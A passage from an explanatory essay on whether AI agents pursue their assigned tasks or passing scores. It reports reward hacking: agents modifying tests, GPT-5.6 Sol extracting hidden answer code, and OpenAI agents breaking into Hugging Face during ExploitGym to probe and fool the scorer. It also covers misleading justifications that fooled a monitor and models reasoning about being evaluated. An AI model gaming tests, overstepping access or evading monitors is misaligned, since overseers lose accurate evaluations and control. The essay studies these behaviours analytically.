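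The option to stop is better evidence of an agent's goal. An agent whose goal is a passing score should ignore it, because stopping gives up the score. GPT-5 stopped often enough to remove most of its cheating, which suggests that it had often cheated because it had no accepted way to finish. But the instructions also told agents to stop when the task contained an error, so the experiment changed their instructions as well as their options. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. We can't say of all these models that their goal was the task, or that it was the score, and for GPT-5 the answer depended on a few sentences of instructions.

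The behavior has continued since these 2025 models. In June 2026 it spoiled an attempt by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

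| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

How METR counts cheating can change its estimate of a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, solves 8 properly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if METR discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would be beyond the model's horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

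All three treatments have a problem, because each needs an assumption about what the model was trying to do. Someone who takes a taxi to the finish of a marathon hasn't shown whether he can run it. Counting his race as a failure understates his ability if he could have run and only wanted the medal. Counting it as a success is absurd, and discarding it leaves no information about him. METR lost its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks this way. It considered none of the three figures robust, and judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

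Everitt and colleagues' method was meant to separate an agent's ability from its goal by estimating ability first. But if the agent also takes shortcuts in the trials that estimate its ability, researchers must already know its goal to measure its ability, which they had hoped to use to infer the goal.

### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after

A month later, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be hacked through the specified weakness. Like Matter's agents, many of these agents therefore had a goal they could not achieve, though this time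 the impossibility was accidental.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept a cheat, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators looked at the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every motive expressed in each agent's reasoning.

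| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

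The main motive of around 60 percent of the agents was to understand or reach the scorer, and the main motive of roughly 30 percent was to find solutions or other agents' records. The evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces before it acts. Their behavior could not show which motive they had, because breaking in would have served either purpose.

The figures are approximate, because AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives and the investigators did not have time to check their work in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They add that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The ranking is still plausible, because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible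 and so had little reason to steal an answer.

The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would examine the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Nobody can explain that effort without mentioning what they believed. Ducasse's prospector, who digs where there is no gold, is in the same position.

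A reader of a Planned Obsolescence blog post, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the problem may be simpler. In this reader's view, the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating with others or hiding information helped it do so. This fits much of what happened if "complete the task" means getting a pass, but not if it means following the instructions, because these allowed only the specified weakness and agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task.

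Interest in their own scores also doesn't explain some of the agents' helpfulness. According to Redwood Research, agents commonly shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments to gain information for the rest, even though the experiments were likely to end their own attempts. But one researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, and the agents may have mistaken one another's requests for instructions and helped out of obedience rather than generosity.

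### The user's purpose or the agent's own

Jonas's chain of command, in which each order leads back to somebody else's purpose, gives a simple account of these agents. A coding agent has its user's goal, the user perhaps has an employer's, and the agent adds no goal of its own.

Much of the evidence fits the view that the agents were roughly following instructions that people had written badly. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the short problems under one set of instructions and 1 percent under another. Repo2Run, the second harness that Matter studied, stopped faking packages only after Matter added a rule and a built-in way to report problems, and replaced its prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests. Even the Hugging Face agents began with an assignment from somebody at OpenAI.

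The account works less well where the instructions ruled out what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues told every agent not to modify the tests, but on the conflicting software tasks the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying them. The instructions for ExploitGym warned that an agent would fail if it used any other weakness. No user or developer intended to break into Hugging Face, so the agents cannot have borrowed that purpose from one.

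The opposing view is that training gave the agents an aim of their own. If training rewards a model whenever the tests pass, it strengthens whatever behavior made them pass, including tricks. The model may develop a lasting tendency to seek passing tests, although its developers wanted working software. Filan raised much the same worry in 2018.

This history is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in the Hugging Face case. The August investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to study this, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Nobody outside the company has examined the training process, so the claim that training gave the agent this aim is still a hypothesis.

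Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sorts agents without tracing where their goals came from. An agent is *delegated* if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning that person has authorized it to act on their behalf and can revoke the authorization. It is *autonomous* if nobody holds one. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, while a coding agent that does a task for a developer is delegated. Owning an agent is different from holding a mandate over it, since one company may run an agent and be able to shut it down while a customer holds the mandate.

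Ferreira's rule helps decide who is responsible for an agent. Under it, the Hugging Face agents were delegated agents that went beyond their mandate, but it does not identify the goal they were pursuing. Ferreira makes a related point about the 1943 paper, that feedback explains how a system regulates its behavior once a target is active, but not which of several possible targets becomes active or whether the system should act, ask or hold back. When the installation failed, Matter's agents could keep looking for the package, make the tests pass or report the problem, and feedback would have regulated any of the three equally well.

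The two sides of the dispute are less opposed than they seem, because an aim can come from somebody else and still belong to the one who pursues it, as the collie's urge to herd does. Going against the maker's purpose isn't enough to make an aim one's own, since a torpedo that turns on its own submarine does that with the same fixed circuit it would use on an enemy. The agents, however, changed methods when one failed, and their choices depended on what they believed about the scorer. Getting a pass therefore seems to have been the agents' aim, and nobody else's, during those runs.

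That conclusion is modest, because such an aim may last only as long as the run, and the same model may behave quite differently under other instructions. It also falls short of Jonas's requirement that success matter to the one who succeeds. Some agents wrote excitedly when they discovered the others, but this is weak evidence that they felt excitement, because language models learn to write from people, who get excited about such things.

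### Behavior, stated reasoning and internal activity

Behavior is the best evidence of which of two goals an agent has, provided someone has found a situation where the goals lead to different actions. It is much weaker evidence that an agent lacks a bad goal. In *ImpossibleBench*, a run that did not pass may have been an honest attempt or a failed attempt to cheat. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks to see whether agents that operate a computer pursue goals regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability. Smaller models looked safer, but only because they were less capable. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation itself, and warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

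An agent's stated reasoning can show what it believed, which its behavior often leaves unclear. Without that reasoning, the agents' mistake about the ExploitGym scorer would have been very hard to discover. The final reports that Guo and colleagues studied left out failures, but chains of thought are more informative, partly because agents sometimes write things there that count against them, such as that a break-in is outside the task. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since a model trained against its chain of thought might learn to hide its intentions.

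An agent's reasoning may not explain its action, even when the reasoning is candid. *Just Do It!?* lists a disconnect between thought and action among the ways its agents failed, and Redwood Research found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. An agent's stated reason may also be an excuse. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and a second model monitoring for cheating accepted this. Zhong and colleagues say it remains unclear whether Claude had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software tasks.

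An agent's internal activity might help identify its goal when the agent writes nothing useful, but researchers have not got far with this approach. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a classifier that Xu and Rivera trained to separate models trained with sparse feedback from models trained with dense feedback, on the assumption that sparse training goes with having a goal. At best, the classifier indicates whether a model is goal-directed, but not what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a finer method could separate closely related goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

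The torpedo's voltage, which could stand for a ship or for a noise, raised the same problem. Suppose a researcher found a pattern inside GPT-5 that appeared whenever the model was working toward a passing test. The pattern might stand for "the tests pass" or for "the program works", which occur together in ordinary tasks. To find out, the researcher would have to watch the pattern on tasks where the tests and the specification disagree, so interpreting the internal evidence would depend on a behavioral experiment.
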